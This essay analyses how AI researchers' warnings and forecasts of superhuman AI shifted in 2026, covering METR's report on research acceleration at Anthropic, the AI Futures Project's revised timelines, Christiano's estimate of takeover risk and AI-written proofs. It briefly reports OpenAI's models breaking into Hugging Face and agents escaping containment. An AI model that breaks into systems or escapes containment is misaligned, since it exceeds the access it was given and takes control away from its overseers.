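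In a simple model, one person speaking publicly can lead others to do the same. Suppose ten colleagues all privately believe that AI could kill everyone. One will say so alone, another will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. After the first person speaks, all ten eventually do, although nobody has changed their mind. If the second person instead waits for two others, nobody follows the first, and an observer might conclude that only one employee in ten is worried. The number of people who speak publicly can therefore change greatly with almost no change in belief.

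The order of events in 2026 fits this model only in part.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 6 September | Pachocki warns against scaling at full speed for much longer |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Hubinger gives an estimate of more than 10% |
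| 3 October | Irving gives an estimate of about 50% |

Hubinger is the clearest case of one colleague prompting another, since he named Coxon and responded within a day. Pachocki cannot have been following Coxon, because he wrote two days earlier. Irving wrote that recent warnings understated the danger, so those warnings probably influenced the timing or tone of the essay. But Irving had also left a government post, which may have made it easier to publish. The July statement could have encouraged all of them by showing that well over a thousand colleagues, including their bosses, were willing to sign something similar. Few people signed once it was public, though, as Field counted 1,224 signatories by 11 August, only 53 more than the 1,171 on the statement. If the signatories encouraged one another, most of that must have happened before publication.

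New evidence could also have changed everyone's beliefs at the same time. The Hugging Face breach came shortly before the July statement, and GPT-6 Astra came out five days before Coxon resigned. A frightening event can make people more worried and also make it more acceptable to say so, and readers can't separate the two effects from public statements alone. Earlier risk estimates from the same people would help. Amodei, for example, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25% for years, so his signing the July statement is weak evidence that he had become more worried.

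Field recommends that the US government regularly interview researchers at the top companies anonymously, to learn what they expect independently of what their employers say. Interviewing the same people each time would also show whether they had changed their minds or become more willing to speak publicly. For example, a jump in their anonymous estimates after the Hugging Face breach, before Coxon wrote anything, would have indicated that they had become more worried. If the estimates had stayed level through September 2026 while public warnings multiplied, the likely explanation would have been a greater willingness to speak.

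## November and December 2026: forecasts shorten within weeks

The people who gave public warnings in September 2026 may have been voicing old beliefs for the first time. The November revisions are easier to interpret, because some of the people who shortened their timelines had published earlier forecasts. Several of them cited the same new evidence, a report on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic.

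### METR's report on Anthropic

Between August and October, a small team from METR, the organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. The team used test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys and interviews with roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The earlier period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

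METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

The factor of two is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Outsiders cannot resolve this uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

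### Who revised their forecasts

METR published its report on 5 November. Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. It defines the first, a "superhuman AI researcher", as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

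| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | November 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026: even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo, the earliest of the group) | All authors: likely in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI as good as the best human experts in every field | Early 2026, as recalled: at least "the better part of a decade" away | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
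| Sentinel, forecasting group | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Superintelligence that people could probably not control | A "hypothetical risk at some point in the future" | One chance in three within a year, without a slowdown |

The Sentinel figures come from Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Of the earlier forecasts, only the AI Futures Project's is a published probability for exactly the same event. Patel recalled his earlier view after changing it, and Christiano described his in words, so the size of their revisions is less certain.

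Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason their forecasts changed. They convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone (80% of a doubling, in proportional terms, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). Less than three months earlier, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

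They also explain that speeding up all progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research depends on labour as well as on computing power for experiments. If progress depended equally on both, as the square root of labour times compute, employees would have to become 1.7², or about 2.9, times as productive to achieve the same speed-up.

The result is less surprising if METR's lower estimate, a factor of 1.4, is right. The same calculation then gives an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.3 (1.4^0.8), which would presumably have been well within the range the group expected in August.

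To get from the acceleration to a date, Lifland and colleagues tried several methods.

| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far AI automates Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
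| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but several of the methods use data from the same company, and two depend on METR's assessment of that company's pace. If that assessment is too high, both results are too early. The last method also gives later dates when its runs must also match a second estimate, an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026.

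Christiano announced his forecasts in three public lectures and in Patel's interview of 16 November, *Paul Christiano* (2026). He had formerly led alignment at OpenAI and AI safety at the US government's institute for testing AI. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If a takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving in that time, a 10% risk overall implies a risk of about 30% once it arrives.

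He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure what they have. "I think they should stop that right now", he said in a lecture, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. A pause would hold back OpenAI's main work, so a wish to help the company is a poor explanation for his demand. His many years in alignment research may still have influenced his forecast.

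### The AI Futures Project's forecasts from 2025 on

The AI Futures Project, a small group, has repeatedly revised its forecasts, moving them both earlier and later. It has also changed the milestones it forecasts, which makes the series easy to misread.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Most likely year 2027; Kokotajlo's median 2028, other authors' later |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
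| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the author |

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out. It then moved later again. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group expects an automated coder before AGI, so a late 2029 median for the coder alone meant a longer timeline than a 2028 median for AGI.

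Early in 2026 the forecasts reversed direction and became shorter. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder by more than a year, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August the group wrote that its timelines had shortened only slightly, but that its methods had improved and it was somewhat more confident in them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

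The group's forecasts shortened between April and August, even though the date changed from "mid-2028" to "before 2029". The April date was for automated programming, while the August one was for automated research, which is harder.

Another false reversal comes from confusing the most likely year with the median. Suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to each year after that. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is the end of 2030, when the total reaches 50%. A journalist who reports the most likely year one year and the median the next will describe a three-year delay, although the forecast has not changed. In November 2025 the group added a note to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later. Two months later it published a longer correction of media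 reports, which Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises.

The group's November title adds to the confusion because it says the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027 "After All", which sounds like a return to the original forecast. In April 2025, every author whose median was 2028 or later thought AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027. In November 2026, all the authors thought a superhuman AI researcher probably would arrive by then. It is less clear whether the group now expects AGI itself sooner, since the authors' probabilities for the stronger milestone range from 35% to 65%.

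The group had also graded its scenario in Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, the group put the figure at about 75%. The scenario shows AI going from full automation of programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 75% of the pace, this period would run from August 2027 to December 2028, 28 to 44 months after publication.

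In November, however, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The grades, which put progress behind the scenario, average many measures over a long period. The five-month figure covers only how much AI was speeding up research by late 2026, so neither result corrects the other.

Forecasts of danger lose their conditions in the same way. Christiano's 10% is for a takeover within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also gives a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That figure has a stronger condition and no one-year limit. Someone who saw the 10% in one article and the 50% in another might think Christiano had become five times as worried within days.

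### What AI-written proofs changed

Patel's main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and that one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. OpenAI then took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

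A mathematical proof changes a forecast about AI research only if mathematics and AI research are similar. Patel argues that they are. Models have done best on well-defined problems with answers that a computer can check, where persistence and wide knowledge help. Mathematicians also want new concepts and theories, but AI companies mostly want anything that makes training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not it leads to a theory. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier by combining known ideas.

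The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good answer for problems that someone has already stated, but it is less convincing for AI research. A proof checker can confirm a proof with little computation, whereas testing a new training method may take a large and expensive experiment, and a method that helps a small model may fail on a big one.

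Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, published *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) on 15 September. He recalled that twenty years earlier, he and many colleagues would have called an AI takeover in their lifetimes a fantasy. They would have said that warning signs would come first, such as agents breaking out of containment and AI solving Millennium Prize problems, and that those would be the time to panic. Both had now happened, and Aaronson concluded that "the wild prophecies have come true".

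Aaronson also criticises people who choose a new test each time AI passes the last one. The criticism is fair when those people had named the earlier test themselves, as Aaronson says he did. But he is describing his test from memory, twenty years later, and he gives no date or probability for what comes next. His comments show that he now takes extreme outcomes more seriously, but not how far his timeline moved.

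On November 23, Anthropic released another proof, this one showing that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the claim that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes Aaronson pouring a glass of wine the next night and blogging about the proof. Aaronson wrote that he is not fond of drinking, but thought the times excused it. Also in late November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude later cut the computer-checked version of that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

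The Navier–Stokes proof came early enough to explain the revisions of 10 and 13 November, but the proof of VP ≠ VNP came too late. The Navier–Stokes proof also came much sooner than most of LEAP's experts and the conference authors had predicted. Seeing it gave people who had made those predictions a good reason to change their forecasts, regardless of what their friends thought.

This makes mathematics one of the better cases for direct exposure, though Aaronson could judge proofs in his own field while Patel mostly had to rely on what specialists said about them. If researchers shorten their timelines more when they can judge the results themselves, theoretical computer scientists should have shortened theirs more in 2026 than researchers in fields where AI has advanced less, such as robotics. A survey could test this by repeating questions that both groups answered in an earlier year.

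Using AI in other kinds of work can make people doubt short forecasts. One reader, who used AI every day at work and saw nothing like what the essay described, asked Patel whether he had "a real job" where he did the same. Patel partly agreed with the reader in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He had argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and he still thought it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. But he had changed his mind about AI research, and about how quickly automating it could remove the other limits.

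### Whether METR's report was new evidence

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the shift toward shorter forecasts but wrote that many of the sudden revisions "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously". He suggested that METR's report from inside Anthropic should not have surprised people, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own pace.

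Much of the evidence was public by the end of September. Patel's essay cites a post in which OpenAI showed that the top 10% of its researchers by AI use had gone from about $1,000 of AI programming a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic had reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Todd found that company leaders' predictions for the next six months had been fairly reliable if one expected them to come true in six to 18 months instead.

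METR's number was close to Anthropic's own. In August, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the estimate in the private version of the same document, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. It considered a factor above two plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

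The difference between "not yet two" and "about two" matters under Anthropic's own rules, which set a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have passed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the project, went further after reading the public report, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that AI appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. That same week, Anthropic had said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

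A change from just under two to about two could hardly justify moving a forecast by a year or more, but METR's report could justify it by making the companies' claims more believable. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 25% chance that research at a company has doubled in speed. The company then says that it has. Because the claim attracts investors, the company would be 90% likely to make it if it were true and 60% likely if it were false, so the outsider's probability rises only to 33%. Then an independent team reports the same thing, which it would be 80% likely to do if it were true and 20% likely if it were false. The outsider's probability rises to 67%, even though the team has only repeated the company's claim.

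A trusted source's report can be evidence even when it repeats what people have already heard. It can also act as a social signal, if people shorten their timelines because doing so has become respectable or because others around them are doing it. If people revised their timelines because METR's findings were evidence, those who already believed the companies should have revised little, and a finding of 1.2 would have made some people's timelines longer. If the report was mainly a social signal, people should keep revising as more respected figures speak, even without new data.

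Mowshowitz's reaction fits the first pattern, since he had believed what the companies said and was not surprised. The AI Futures Project is a stronger case, because its August model recorded what the group expected before METR published anything. A result that the model had given less than a 4% chance ought to change the forecast.

The statistician Olle Häggström's account shows something of both patterns. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), he writes that recent events had already led him to shorten his timelines, and that Patel's interview with Christiano "adds further fuel to this process". He gives Christiano's words weight because he considers him among the most respected and qualified researchers in the field. It is reasonable to listen to an expert who may know more, but if Christiano's forecast rests partly on METR's report, someone who revises once for the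 report and again for Christiano has counted some of the evidence twice.

This risk was high in November because many of the people involved were connected. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on hers. Patel then interviewed Christiano, and Häggström responded to that interview the next day. Patel also says he changed his mind over three months of debating the question with other people. These forecasts, like the reversals of Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter, are not independent.

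Before METR's next report, the Forecasting Research Institute could ask LEAP's members what acceleration they expect METR to find, and what they would forecast if it found 1.2, 1.7 or 2.5. If members then changed their forecasts as they had said they would, they could attribute the change to the evidence. If they changed their forecasts much more than that, or by the same amount whatever METR found, other people's reactions would be a more likely cause.

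### People who moved less

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely supported its findings, but on 22 November he published *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), subtitled "people are updating too quickly". His main objection is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that this leads quickly to AI that beats experts in every field, since other fields need data that AI researchers cannot simply produce. METR's report contains no evidence on the step from one to the other.

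Forecasts of top-expert AI depend heavily on how likely this step is. Suppose two people both see a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If one of them thinks it would then have an 80% chance of leading to top-expert AI by the end of the year, that person should give top-expert AI a 48% chance. If the other puts the chance of that second step at 20%, they should say 12%. METR's findings can raise the first probability for both people without changing their disagreement about the second.

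Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments contributed to the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but a company that runs many more experiments can also improve its models faster. If extra experiments explain much of the doubling, AI assistance explains less than 80% of it, and there is less reason to expect better AI to keep speeding up AI progress.

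Mowshowitz also moved less than the AI Futures Project, although he thought others had been slow. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%, and worried that some people now expected superintelligence that year instead of considering it a possibility.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a later median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November. Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI repeatedly improves itself using a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, which could produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is not strong enough to expect this and puts its probability over the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

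Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their dates of 2040 and 2027 suggest, because Erdil's date is for full automation and Kokotajlo's is for automating AI research. Patel compared their forecasts for one event, AI becoming more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave it about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Both agreed that even a 20% chance calls for serious planning. Erdil also works for a frontier company, so not all employees of such companies have very short timelines.

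Events by the end of 2027 will only partly settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Kokotajlo considers full automation of AI research that year only slightly more likely than not. If it does not happen, someone undecided between the two should shift the odds towards Erdil by a factor of about two at most, because Kokotajlo gave that outcome a little under 50% and even a forecaster certain of it would have given it 100%. Erdil has also made some nearer predictions that are easier to check, including that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
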